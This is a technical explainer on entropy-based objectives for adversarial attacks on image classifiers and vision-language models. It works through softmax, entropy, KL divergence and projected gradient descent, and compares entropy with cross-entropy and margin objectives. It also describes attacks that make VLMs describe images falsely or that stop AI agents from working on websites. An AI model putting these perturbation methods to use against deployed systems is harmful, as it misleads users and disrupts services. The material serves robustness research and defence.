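# Entropy-based objectives in adversarial attacks on neural networks

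## Predictions, uncertainty and attacks: the basic terms

An adversarial attack on a neural network is a deliberate change to the network's input, usually a small one, that makes the output wrong. The attacker chooses a number computed from the output, called the attack objective, and searches for the change that maximizes it. Most attacks on image classifiers use an objective that grows as the correct answer loses probability. Entropy-based attacks instead use the model's uncertainty as the objective, so the attacker looks for an input on which the model spreads its probability over many answers and does not need to know the correct one.

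Attackers can have practical reasons to raise a model's uncertainty. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Angioni et al., 2023) describes an attacker who makes a medical system more uncertain so that doctors spend time on unnecessary checks. *Adversarial Confusion Attack* (Hoscilowicz and Janicki, 2025) proposes putting high-entropy images on websites to stop AI agents from operating there. It targets vision-language models (VLMs), which take an image and text as input and generate text. The harm from the extra uncertainty depends on how a system turns probabilities into an answer.

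### From an image to a decision

Take a classifier that sorts photographs into cat, dog and fox, and give it a photograph of a cat. The input is a long list of numbers: a red, a green and a blue value for every pixel, each from 0 to 255 (many programs rescale them to run from 0 to 1). From these the network computes one raw score per class, the logit. Say the logits are 1.95 for cat, 0.69 for dog and 0 for fox. Logits can take any value, including negative ones, so a function called the softmax turns them into probabilities:

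pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of class i. The three exponentials are about 7, 2 and 1, which add up to 10, so the probabilities are p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). The classifier's decision is the class with the highest probability, here cat. The decision has flipped if a change to the image gives another class the highest probability.

The decision depends only on the order of the logits, while the probabilities depend on the gaps between them. Adding 5 to all three logits changes neither the decision nor the probabilities. Doubling the logits changes the probabilities to (0.91, 0.07, 0.02), so the classifier still picks cat, but with much less uncertainty. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, note that multiplying all of a classifier's logits by a positive constant leaves its decision on every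 input unchanged, though its uncertainty can be quite different.

### Entropy, cross-entropy and KL divergence

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

H(p) = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

The quantity −log pᵢ is large for improbable outcomes. Entropy, H, is the average of this quantity over all outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. For p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the three terms are 0.250, 0.322 and 0.230, so H = 0.802 nats. Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and reaches its maximum, log K, when all K outcomes are equally likely. For three classes the maximum is 1.099 nats, so the entropy for the cat photograph is 73% of the maximum.

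Cross-entropy compares the model's distribution p with a target distribution q, and is defined as −Σ qᵢ log pᵢ. A label puts all of q on the correct class, so the sum reduces to −log of the probability that the model gives that class. For the cat photograph this is −log 0.7 = 0.357. If the photograph had shown a fox, the same output would have a cross-entropy of −log 0.1 = 2.303, but its entropy would still be 0.802. An attacker therefore needs the label to maximise cross-entropy but not to maximise entropy.

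The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution has moved from another:

KL(p||q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. For example, let p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and let q be the uniform distribution, which gives each of the three classes a probability of 1/3. The terms are 0.7 log 2.1 = 0.519, 0.2 log 0.6 = −0.102 and 0.1 log 0.3 = −0.120, so KL(p||uniform) = 0.297. Swapping the arguments gives a different value, KL(uniform||p) = 0.324, so anyone who uses KL as a penalty must choose an order.

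Entropy and the divergence from uniform are two readings of one quantity. Each qᵢ equals 1/K, so

KL(p||uniform) = Σ pᵢ log(K pᵢ) = log K + Σ pᵢ log pᵢ = log K − H(p)

The middle step uses the fact that the probabilities sum to 1. Since log K is fixed, increasing the entropy reduces the KL divergence from the uniform distribution by the same amount. In the table below, the entropy and KL columns add up to 1.099 in each row.

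| Probabilities for cat, dog, fox | Entropy | Cross-entropy if cat is correct | KL from uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.91, 0.07, 0.02 | 0.355 | 0.097 | 0.744 |
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.802 | 0.357 | 0.297 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.099 | 1.099 | 0 |

Maximising entropy thus means moving towards the uniform distribution, where all the options tie.

### Adversarial examples and threat models

Croce and Hein define an adversarial example for a classifier as a valid image that is within a distance ε of an image the classifier gets right, but that the classifier assigns to a different class. The number ε is the perturbation budget. For images, the usual distance is the largest change to any single colour value, called the ℓ∞ norm. *Few Tokens Matter* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2025) presents an entropy attack on VLMs and uses the common budget of 8/255, which lets the attack change every colour value at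 once, each by up to 8 steps out of 255 in either direction.

The budget is a rough measure of how similar the changed image looks to the original. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, choose the set of allowed changes to capture visual similarity, and leave richer notions of similarity to future research. If the budget is too large, it no longer keeps the images similar. Hoscilowicz and Janicki test ε = 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, about two and a half steps out of 255, and report that the change is invisible. They also test ε = 1.0, which lets any pixel take any value, so the original picture can disappear entirely. The results at these two settings are hardly comparable, even though both come from the same objective.

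A model that writes text has no single class to get wrong, so Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in their survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, use a looser definition that requires only an undesired output. They write x for the input, δ for the change, F for the model and L for a loss, a number that measures how far an output lies from a reference answer. An untargeted attack looks for the δ within the budget that maximises L(F(x + δ), y_true), the distance from the true answer. A targeted attack minimises L(F(x + δ), y_target), the distance from an answer the attacker chooses. In a targeted attack described in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026), a VLM describes a military tank as an ambulance. Entropy maximisation is untargeted, although its formula does not include y_true.

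A threat model is a description of what the attacker can change and what the attacker knows. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients through it. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access lies in between. For example, the attacker may have the image-processing component but know nothing about the language model behind it. Of 65 works that Jain and colleagues tabulate, 36 assume black-box access, 16 white-box and 4 grey-box, and 9 mix several levels.

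Black-box attackers often rely on transfer, which means building the image against a model they have access to and hoping that it also works on the target model. Transferred attacks are usually weaker. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the most robust classifier that Mądry and colleagues trained kept 46% accuracy against their white-box attack and more than 64% against black-box and transfer attacks.

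### Projected gradient descent

White-box attackers need a way to search the allowed images, and the standard one is projected gradient descent (PGD). One step, in the form that Mądry and colleagues use, is

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL) )

The gradient ∇ₓL says, for each colour value in the current image xₜ, whether the objective L would rise or fall if that value went up slightly. The sign function keeps the direction and discards the size, so every value with a nonzero gradient moves by the same small amount α. The projection Π then pulls any value that has left the budget back to its edge. (The word "descent" is a leftover from minimisation. The attacker climbs.)

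Suppose PGD starts with a colour value of 100, the budget ε is 8 and the step size is 2. If the gradient stays positive, the first four steps raise the value to 102, 104, 106 and 108. The fifth step would take it to 110, so the projection returns it to 108. An older method, the fast gradient sign method, takes one step of size ε. PGD recomputes the gradient at each of its many smaller steps, because the gradient changes as the image does.

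Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points inside the budget around each of five images and found that the final values of the objective lay close together, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no other gradient-based method would do much better. Croce and Hein, however, identify the fixed step size as one reason PGD can fail. Their variant, Auto-PGD, halves the step when progress stalls and resumes from the best image so far. With cross-entropy as the objective, the classifiers they compared had an average accuracy of 54.84% under the best fixed-step version and 54.00% under Auto-PGD. Auto-PGD is only slightly stronger on average, but a failed attack may still be the result of a poor search rather than a more robust model.

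The PGD step is the same whatever L is. Croce and Hein define the method for an arbitrary function, then run it with cross-entropy, a margin objective (the highest wrong logit minus the correct one) and a rescaled variant of the margin. Ledda and colleagues use an uncertainty estimate as L, with a sign that determines whether the attack raises or lowers it. *AttackBench* (2024), which compares more than 100 implementations of gradient-based attacks, also first sorts them by their main components. Replacing L with H(p) turns a standard attack into an entropy attack; the budget, step and projection stay the same.

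### Text, one position at a time

A VLM has more parts than a classifier. In the description by Jain and colleagues, an encoder turns the image into vectors, a fusion stage combines these with the vectors for the text, and a decoder produces the output. The output is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Dynamic Token Reweighting for Robust Vision-Language Models* (2025) writes the process as

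yᵢ ~ P( · | text, image, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁ )

The model draws token i from a distribution that depends on the prompt, the image and every token it has already produced. This is called autoregressive generation. Choosing each token is a classification problem whose classes are all the tokens in the vocabulary, so logits, softmax and entropy are defined as they are for a classifier. He and colleagues define the entropy at position t this way.

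The maximum entropy, log K, grows with the number of tokens K included in the softmax, so an entropy value for a VLM means little without K. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the maximum is 10.8 nats. Hoscilowicz and Janicki keep only the 50 highest logits before applying the softmax, partly to make models with different vocabularies comparable, and this lowers the maximum to log 50 = 3.9 nats.

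Two common ways to choose a token from the distribution are greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token, and sampling, which draws one at random according to the probabilities. If the model has written "A" and gives "cat", "dog" and "fox" the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, greedy decoding always produces "cat", while sampling produces another token in about three runs in ten. An attack that flattens the distribution but leaves "cat" the most probable token has no effect on that token under greedy decoding, but it makes errors more frequent under sampling. With either method, the chosen token becomes part of the input for every later position, so if "dog" is chosen, the rest of the caption continues from "dog".

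This dependence is a problem for gradient-based attacks, because choosing a token is a discrete step that passes back no useful gradient. Teacher forcing avoids the problem. The attacker feeds the model a fixed text, such as the model's own caption for the unaltered image, and records the predicted distribution at every position. (The name comes from training, where the fixed text is the correct answer.) These distributions are all smooth functions of the pixels, so PGD can work on any or all of them. He et al. use one such pass over the clean caption to find the positions where the model is most uncertain. The drawback is that each distribution is conditioned on the fixed text. If the attacked model chooses a different third token when it generates freely, the distributions recorded from the fourth position on no longer apply to the caption it is writing.

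### Three meanings of quality

In papers on these attacks, "quality" can mean how unchanged the input looks (which the budget approximates), how fluent the output is (whether it reads as ordinary language), or whether the output is correct.

An attack can make a model's output false but leave it fluent. He et al. show a photograph of a toddler at a table with a spoon and a chocolate cupcake. After their attack, the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-3B fluently describes someone in a baby-doll costume with a spoon tied to their neck by a rope. In a second example, the same model describes a street scene with motorcycles as a stunt about a British general election. This caption is wrong from its first line, and partway through it also loses fluency, breaking down into stray letters and digits.

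Correctness also needs a reference, which can be either the original image or the altered one. *Break the Visual Perception* (2024), an attack on the image encoder of VLMs, compares the outputs with reference captions. That works when the altered image still looks like the original, but it may not when the size of the alteration is unlimited. Hoscilowicz and Janicki turned a screenshot of a web page into something close to noise and asked several commercial models to describe it. GPT-5.1 described a scene from a soccer match. Gemini 3.0 answered that the image appeared to be static or noise, which is correct for the altered image but not for the original page. Hoscilowicz and Janicki scored this answer as a failed attack, which is fair if the aim is to confuse the model. If the aim were only to keep the model from reading the page, the attack would have succeeded.

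## What maximising entropy does to a single prediction

PGD changes an image by following the gradient of its objective, so what an entropy attack does depends on the gradient of entropy. By the chain rule, the gradient of any objective L with respect to the image x is

∇ₓL = Σⱼ (∂L/∂zⱼ) ∇ₓzⱼ

The factor ∇ₓzⱼ describes how the logit of class j responds to each pixel. It is a property of the network, so it is the same for every objective. The factor ∂L/∂zⱼ is a weight that depends on the objective. The attack favours pixel changes that raise logit j if this weight is positive, and changes that lower it if the weight is negative. PGD keeps only the sign of the gradient for each pixel, so its step depends on the signs and relative sizes of the weights but not on their overall scale.

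### The gradient of entropy

Raising one logit changes every probability, because the softmax divides by a sum over all the classes. The derivative of the softmax is

∂pᵢ/∂zⱼ = pᵢ(1[i=j] − pⱼ)

where 1[i=j] is 1 if i and j are the same class and 0 otherwise. The derivative of −pᵢ log pᵢ with respect to pᵢ is −(log pᵢ + 1). Multiplying the two and summing over i gives

∂H/∂zⱼ = −Σᵢ (log pᵢ + 1) pᵢ (1[i=j] − pⱼ)

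= −pⱼ(log pⱼ + 1) + pⱼ Σᵢ pᵢ(log pᵢ + 1)

= −pⱼ(log pⱼ + 1) + pⱼ(1 − H)

= −pⱼ(log pⱼ + H)

The third line follows because Σ pᵢ log pᵢ = −H and the probabilities sum to 1. *STARE* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) derives the same formula to stop entropy from collapsing while a language model is trained with reinforcement learning. *STAG* (2024) uses the same softmax derivative to adapt classifiers to new data while they are in use.

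The quantity −log pⱼ is the surprisal of option j, and H is the average surprisal. As Luo and colleagues point out, raising an option's logit therefore raises the entropy if its surprisal is above average, and lowers it if its surprisal is below average. The dividing line is a probability of exp(−H), which is 0.449 for the cat photograph from the previous section, where p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and H = 0.802. Cat is above the line and dog and fox are below it, so the attack pushes cat's logit down and the other two up.

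### Three objectives on the same photograph

The formula gives −0.7 × (−0.357 + 0.802) = −0.312 for cat, 0.162 for dog and 0.150 for fox. The three weights add up to zero because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

The cross-entropy objective has simpler weights, pⱼ − 1 for the correct class and pⱼ for every other class. The margin objective has weights of −1 for the correct class, +1 for the strongest wrong class and 0 for the rest. The table compares the three objectives for the cat photograph and for a more confident prediction.

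| Objective | Weights for cat, dog, fox at p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | Weights at p = (0.98, 0.015, 0.005) |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | −0.312, 0.162, 0.150 | −0.087, 0.061, 0.026 |
| Cross-entropy | −0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | −0.02, 0.015, 0.005 |
| Margin | −1, 1, 0 | −1, 1, 0 |

All three objectives lower the cat logit, but they divide the upward push on the other logits differently. The margin objective gives all of it to dog, the class closest to overtaking cat. Cross-entropy gives dog twice as much as fox, in proportion to their probabilities. Entropy gives the two almost equal amounts, because fox's higher surprisal nearly makes up for its lower probability.

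Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) compare the gradients of several objectives, though not entropy, in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*. They argue that cross-entropy explores many directions at once, which may make it hard to concentrate on the best one. By the same argument, entropy should do slightly worse on this photograph, since nearly half its upward push goes to fox.

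### Confident predictions

In the second column of the table, the classifier gives cat a probability of 0.98. The entropy is only 0.109 nats, and both probability-based objectives have much smaller weights than before. The cat weight is −0.087 for entropy and −0.02 for cross-entropy. The margin weights have not changed, because they do not depend on the probabilities.

With two classes, the difference between entropy and cross-entropy has an exact form. Let p be the probability of the top class and d = log(p/(1 − p)) its lead over the other class in logits. Then the weights on the top logit are

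- entropy: −p(1 − p)d
- cross-entropy: −(1 − p)

Both weights go to zero as p approaches 1, but the entropy weight is pd times the cross-entropy weight. Because the lead d grows as the logarithm of 1/(1 − p), entropy's gradient vanishes more slowly by a logarithmic factor. At a lead of 20, the cross-entropy weight is about 2 × 10⁻⁹ and the entropy weight about 4 × 10⁻⁸. With more classes, the factor also depends on how the remaining probability is spread, but it still grows logarithmically.

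This advantage is limited because PGD discards the size of the gradient. A larger gradient helps only if the smaller one would have been lost to rounding. Rounding is enough of a concern that one of the existing losses Xie and colleagues test was designed to reduce floating-point errors. When the prediction is confident, the ratios between the weights are nearly the same for both objectives (entropy gives dog 70% of the upward push and cross-entropy gives it 75%), so an entropy attack begins much like a cross-entropy attack.

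### Where the climb ends

The two objectives diverge as the prediction becomes less certain. Suppose there are only two classes, cat and dog, and the photograph shows a cat. When cat has a probability of 0.6, the entropy weight on its logit is −0.097. At 0.5 the weight is zero. At 0.4, with dog now ahead, it is +0.097, so the next step raises cat again. Entropy is highest when the classes are tied, and its gradient pushes the prediction back towards the tie from either side. The cross-entropy weights at the same three points are −0.4, −0.5 and −0.6, so cross-entropy pushes cat down harder after the prediction flips than before.

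With three or more classes, the uniform distribution is the only point with finite logits where every weight is zero, because zero weights require log pⱼ = −H for every j, which makes all the probabilities equal. Maximising entropy therefore doesn't stop at a tie between the top two classes: at (0.45, 0.45, 0.1), the weights are −0.068, −0.068 and 0.135, so cat and dog both fall while fox rises.

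Just before such a tie, the entropy objective pushes the runner-up's score down. The next table shows the prediction for the photograph as it changes from a confident correct answer to a wrong one. The last column gives the cosine between the two sets of weights, which is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposed.

| Probabilities for cat, dog, fox | Entropy weights | Cross-entropy weights | Cosine |
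|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98, 0.015, 0.005 | −0.087, 0.061, 0.026 | −0.02, 0.015, 0.005 | 0.999 |
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | −0.312, 0.162, 0.150 | −0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.99 |
| 0.45, 0.44, 0.11 | −0.074, −0.063, 0.137 | −0.55, 0.44, 0.11 | 0.24 |
| 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.162, −0.312, 0.150 | −0.8, 0.7, 0.1 | −0.82 |

In the third row, dog is one percentage point short of taking the lead, and the entropy weight on its logit is negative. In the last row, dog has become the predicted class, and maximising entropy pushes the prediction back towards the original class.

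An experiment in *Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense* (2025) fits this pattern. The paper proposes a defence that relies on adversarial images having low entropy, and tests it against an attacker who adds entropy maximisation to the usual classification loss. Giving the entropy term more weight strengthened the attack up to a threshold and weakened it beyond that. The paper attributes this to the entropy and cross-entropy gradients aligning in the early stages. The cosines above suggest the same, but they compare directions in the logits, and how well the gradients align in the pixels also depends on the network.

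Suppose an attacker could set the logits directly and moved them in tiny steps along the entropy gradient. The distribution would approach uniform and cat's lead would shrink with every step, but no other class would ever overtake it. If another class ever tied with cat, the entropy gradient would be the same for both logits, so they would move together from then on.

Some methods maximise entropy only to bring a prediction close to a tie between classes, and the predicted class does not have to change. *Data-Free Hard-Label Robustness Stealing Attack* (2023) describes a way to copy a classifier by training a clone on the labels the classifier assigns to images. The most informative images are close to the boundaries between classes, so the method makes them by taking signed-gradient steps that increase the entropy of the clone's prediction. According to the paper, images near a boundary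 usually have high entropy, and this objective lets an image settle among several similar classes instead of all of them.

### What the attacker gives up without a label

Maximising entropy requires no labels, which *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations* (2019) counts as a practical advantage in a different setting. There, an encoder learns to hide a sensitive attribute, such as a person's gender, from a second network that tries to predict it. The encoder maximises the entropy of that network's prediction, so it can also learn from images where the attribute isn't recorded. A uniform prediction is the right goal here because, if the second network were reliably wrong about an attribute with two values, anyone could recover the truth by reversing its answers.

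Maximising entropy doesn't require the true label, but this is only partly an advantage for an attacker who wants errors. Entropy depends only on the set of probabilities, not on which class has which one. The outputs (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) both have an entropy of 0.802, although only one classifies the cat correctly. For any correct output, swapping the top two probabilities gives a wrong output with the same entropy, so no entropy value can confirm that an attack has succeeded. An attacker can also usually replace the label easily, by taking the model's prediction on the unaltered image as y and using cross-entropy or the margin to move away from it.

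Cross-entropy has a weaker form of the same problem. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, illustrate it with two possible outputs of a classifier with K classes, where the first class is correct. With K = 10 and a small offset of 0.001, their outputs are:

- output A: 0.101 for the correct class, 0.099 for one wrong class and 0.1 for each of the other eight
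- output B: 0.499 for the correct class, 0.501 for one wrong class and 0 for the rest

Output A is narrowly correct, and output B is a misclassification. The cross-entropy is 2.29 nats for A and 0.70 for B, and these values approach log 10 = 2.30 and log 2 = 0.69 as the offset shrinks towards zero. An attacker who can reach both outputs and maximises cross-entropy will choose A and miss the misclassification. Maximising entropy leads to the same wrong choice, since the entropy is 2.30 nats for A and 0.69 for B. Maximising the margin objective leads the attacker to choose B, since the margin is −0.010 for A and +0.004 for B.

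Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) show in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* that the cross-entropy of a correct output can take any value between 0 and log K, where K is the number of classes. The cross-entropy of an error can be as low as log 2, so a value between log 2 and log K doesn't determine whether the output is correct. This ambiguous range grows with K and disappears when there are only two classes. For any K, a cross-entropy above log K guarantees an error. Under their definition, which counts a tie as an error, the margin is negative for every correct output and zero or positive for every error.

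An attacker on a real network might never face the choice in the ten-class example, so Robey and colleagues also construct a small classifier in which the problem does arise. Its input is a pair of numbers (x₁, x₂), and its three logits are −x₂, −x₁ and x₁. At the starting point (0, −1), the logits are (1, 0, 0), and the first class is correct. The attacker may move the input by a distance of up to 0.8.

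The cross-entropy optimum raises x₂ by 0.8, which lowers the correct logit to 0.2 and leaves the other two at 0, so the prediction is still correct. The margin optimum moves the input diagonally, which lowers the correct logit less but also raises a wrong one, and the prediction changes. The first two rows of the table give the values of all three objectives for these two outputs.

| Logits after the attack | Top class | Margin | Cross-entropy | Entropy |
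|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0, 0 | correct | −0.20 | 0.970 | 1.094 |
| 0.43, −0.57, 0.57 | wrong | 0.13 | 0.920 | 1.007 |
| 0.2, −0.8, 0.8 | wrong | 0.60 | 1.160 | 0.933 |

Entropy has the same optimum as cross-entropy here, so both attacks fail even though a flip is within reach.

The third row uses the kind of budget that is usual for images, where each input value may change independently by up to 0.8. The attacker can make the largest change to both x₁ and x₂, which gives the highest cross-entropy within the budget, so the cross-entropy attack now succeeds. The entropy attack still fails. It selects the first row, because raising one wrong logit and lowering the other makes the distribution less even.

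Robey and colleagues prove that the margin, by contrast, is positive at its maximum over all wrong classes and all allowed changes exactly when an adversarial example exists within the budget, and that the input reaching a positive maximum is such an example. This guarantee applies only to the true maximum, which a gradient search on a deep network may not reach, so how often each objective succeeds in practice has to be measured.

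### The nearest tie

An attacker can flip a prediction without bringing the distribution close to uniform, and KL divergence can measure how much smaller a change is enough. Let q be a distribution in which cat and dog share the highest probability. The q closest to the original prediction p minimises KL(p||q), which means maximising Σ pᵢ log qᵢ. Because cat and dog have the same probability in q, their shared value depends only on their combined probability in p, p₁ + p₂. The best q gives each of them half of that sum and leaves every other class's probability unchanged.

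For the cat photograph, this turns (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) into (0.45, 0.45, 0.1). The cost is

KL(p||q) = 0.7 log(0.7/0.45) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.45) = 0.309 − 0.162 = 0.147

The nearest tie, between cat and the runner-up, has a KL divergence of 0.147 from the original prediction. The tie between cat and fox at (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) has a divergence of 0.253, and the uniform distribution has one of 0.297, about twice that of the nearest tie. Any distribution in which another class has overtaken cat has a divergence of at least 0.147.

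The reverse order, KL(q||p), gives a slightly different tie. There the best q replaces the top two probabilities with their geometric mean, √(p₁p₂), and then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. For the photograph this gives about (0.441, 0.441, 0.118). The cost has a closed form, which appears in *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025):

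KL(q||p) = −log(1 − (√p₁ − √p₂)²)

This comes to 0.164 nats for the photograph, compared with 0.324 for the uniform distribution. *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* (2018) proves a more general bound for the Rényi divergences, which include KL as a special case. Both papers use the result for defence. If a change to the input moves the output distribution by less than this distance, the top class stays the same.

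For the averaged tie, KL(p||q) equals the increase in entropy, which is 0.147 (from 0.802 to 0.949). But an attack can raise entropy by that much without coming near a tie. The distribution (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) has an entropy of 0.950, slightly above the tie's, yet cat is still three times as likely as either of the other classes. An attack can also change the predicted class without raising entropy at all. The distribution (0.49, 0.51, 0) predicts dog, and its entropy is only 0.693, lower than for the original photograph.

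### How an entropy attack can change the answer anyway

The objective alone does not explain why entropy attacks produce flips. One reason is that PGD takes steps of a fixed size. Take a two-class classifier whose logits are linear in the pixels, where cat leads by 1.0 and each step changes the lead by 0.4. The lead goes to 0.6, then 0.2, then −0.2. Dog is now ahead with a probability of 0.55, and the gradient reverses. The lead then alternates between 0.2 and −0.2, so the prediction is cat after 10 steps but dog after 11. Keeping the image with the highest entropy does not determine the predicted class, because the entropy is the same on both sides. A more careful search makes this kind of flip less likely. If the step size were halved once the attack stalled, as it is in Auto-PGD, the next step would make the two logits equal.

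Limits on how pixels can change the logits can also cause a wrong answer. The argument that cat always keeps its lead depends on the attacker being able to set each logit freely. In a real network, every pixel affects several logits, and the budget rules out most combinations. Suppose the only available changes remove evidence for cat, for example by blurring its whiskers, and leave the dog and fox logits alone. Dog then remains twice as likely as fox. As the cat logit falls, the probabilities of cat, dog and fox reach (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), where the entropy is 1.055. The entropy peaks slightly later, at 1.061, when the probabilities are about (0.35, 0.44, 0.22). Dog is the most likely class at this maximum, so the attack produces a wrong answer without overshooting.

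Some predictions are also close to a tie before the attack. With probabilities of (0.36, 0.35, 0.29), the nearest tie is 0.00007 nats away, about one two-thousandth of the distance for the cat photograph. Almost any disturbance could reverse the order of the top two classes, so a flip here is weak evidence of the objective's effect. The same applies to positions in a generated text where the two most likely tokens have nearly equal probabilities, which is one reason to target those positions.

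Finally, a flatter distribution makes errors more frequent under sampling even when the top token stays the same, and this effect compounds over a longer text. If the top token has a probability of 0.7 at each of ten positions, sampling reproduces the greedy text in 2.8% of runs. If the probability falls to 0.6, it does so in 0.6% of runs.

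## Entropy compared with cross-entropy and margin objectives on classifiers

Researchers compare attack objectives by running the same search with each objective against the same classifiers. They measure robust accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly under attack, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. The main comparisons cover cross-entropy and several kinds of margin, but not entropy. They still show why an objective can fail on a real network, and some of the reasons also apply to entropy.

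### Four objectives that use the correct label

Let y be the correct class and m the wrong class with the highest logit. The objectives are

- cross-entropy: −log p_y
- margin: z_m − z_y
- difference-of-logits ratio (DLR): (z_m − z_y) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)
- probability margin: p_m − p_y

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. The margin comes from a 2017 attack by Carlini and Wagner, DLR from Croce and Hein, and the probability margin from Xie and colleagues. For the cat photograph, with probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the four values are 0.357, −1.25, −0.64 and −0.5.

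The plain margin, DLR and the probability margin all change sign when the prediction flips, but they differ in how they move the logits. The table gives their weights for cat, dog and fox at three points on the way from a correct prediction to a wrong one.

| Objective | (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | (0.45, 0.44, 0.11) | (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | −1, 1, 0 | −1, 1, 0 | −1, 1, 0 |
| DLR | −0.18, 0.51, −0.33 | −0.70, 0.71, −0.01 | −0.51, 0.18, 0.33 |
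| Probability margin | −0.35, 0.30, 0.05 | −0.45, 0.44, 0.00 | −0.30, 0.35, −0.05 |

In the first column, a DLR attack mostly raises dog's logit and lowers fox's. Lowering the third-placed class increases the denominator, so cat's lead shrinks relative to the spread of the logits. Croce and Hein chose the denominator to favour outputs where the top two classes are close and the third is behind them. An entropy attack instead raises fox's logit at all three points.

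Just before the flip, in the middle column, all three objectives have nearly the same effect, lowering cat and raising dog by equal amounts. An entropy attack lowers dog at this point.

After the flip, a DLR attack also starts to raise fox, which would drop cat to third place. The probability margin can never exceed 1, so its weights shrink as the wrong class's probability approaches 1. Cross-entropy and the plain margin have no upper limit. Robust accuracy depends only on whether the prediction flips, so these differences matter only if they affect whether the input stays misclassified during the search.

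Xie and colleagues relate the probability margin to the other objectives. The plain margin is the sum of −log p_y and log p_m, so the attack gives equal weight to lowering the probability of the correct class, p_y, and raising that of one chosen wrong class, p_m. The gradient of the probability margin combines the gradients of the same two terms but weights them by p_y and p_m. While the classifier is confident in the correct class, p_y is much larger than p_m and the attack behaves like a cross-entropy attack, which tries many wrong classes. As the strongest wrong class gains probability, the attack concentrates on it.

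### Logit scale and vanishing gradients

Multiplying every logit by the same positive constant doesn't change the classifier's decisions, but it can make an attack fail. For the cat photograph with its logits scaled this way, the next table shows the weight that cross-entropy and entropy each put on the cat logit, and the share of the upward push on logits that goes to dog, the runner-up.

| Logits multiplied by | Cross-entropy weight on cat | Entropy weight on cat | Dog's share, cross-entropy | Dog's share, entropy |
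|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.63 | −0.037 | 52% | 22% |
| 1 | −0.30 | −0.31 | 67% | 52% |
| 10 | −3.6 × 10⁻⁶ | −4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | over 99% | over 99% |
| 100 | −4 × 10⁻⁵⁵ | −5 × 10⁻⁵³ | over 99% | over 99% |

Most networks compute in single precision, which cannot represent numbers much smaller than 10⁻⁴⁵, so both weights in the last row round to zero. The sign of zero is zero, so PGD does not move the image. Before rounding, the entropy weight is about 125 times the cross-entropy weight, but this lets the classifier's lead grow by only about 5 more before the entropy gradient also rounds to zero.

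DLR stays at −0.64 in every row because the scaling constant cancels in the ratio. The margin grows with the constant, but its gradient keeps the same sign, so only an extreme rescaling could stop PGD from using it. The probability margin has the same weakness as cross-entropy because its weights also contain the tiny probabilities. At a scale of 10, its weight on cat is about −7 × 10⁻⁶.

Croce and Hein tested the effect on a CIFAR-10 classifier that Atzmon and colleagues had published as a defence. They ran 100 steps of PGD with cross-entropy on 1,000 images, after dividing the logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. Without the division, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack hardly worked. Dividing the logits alone gave a much more accurate estimate of the classifier's robustness. In their main comparison, which used the original logits, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy reduced the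 accuracy only from 81.30% to 78.94%. The best fixed-step attack with the margin objective reduced it to 40.21%, so nearly half of the apparent robustness came from the size of the logits.

An older experiment may show a milder form of the same problem. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports that training handwritten-digit networks with an extra entropy term widened the gaps between their logits. The networks became more robust to white-box attacks but not significantly more robust to black-box ones. This would be expected if the training had weakened the gradients that white-box attackers rely on but left the classifier's decisions about as fragile as before.

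Dividing the logits is a simple remedy for cross-entropy, but it changes what an entropy attack does. When the logits are small,

H(p) ≈ log K − ½ Var(z)

where Var(z) is the variance of the K logits, with each class counted equally. Maximising entropy then means pulling every logit towards the average. In the first row of the table, the average is only just above dog's logit, so dog gets 22% of the upward push and fox gets the rest. With many classes, the runner-up is often above the average, and then the attack lowers its logit from the first step. An attacker who rescales the logits for an entropy attack therefore has to avoid two problems: large logits make the gradient vanish, and small ones direct it away from the nearest wrong class.

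### Results on 43 defended classifiers

Croce and Hein compared cross-entropy, the margin and DLR on 43 classifiers from published defences. They gave every attack 100 steps and five restarts. For each objective, they ran six versions of PGD with a fixed step size, as well as their own Auto-PGD. The table gives the average robust accuracy.

| Objective | Best fixed-step version | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|
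| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Margin | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

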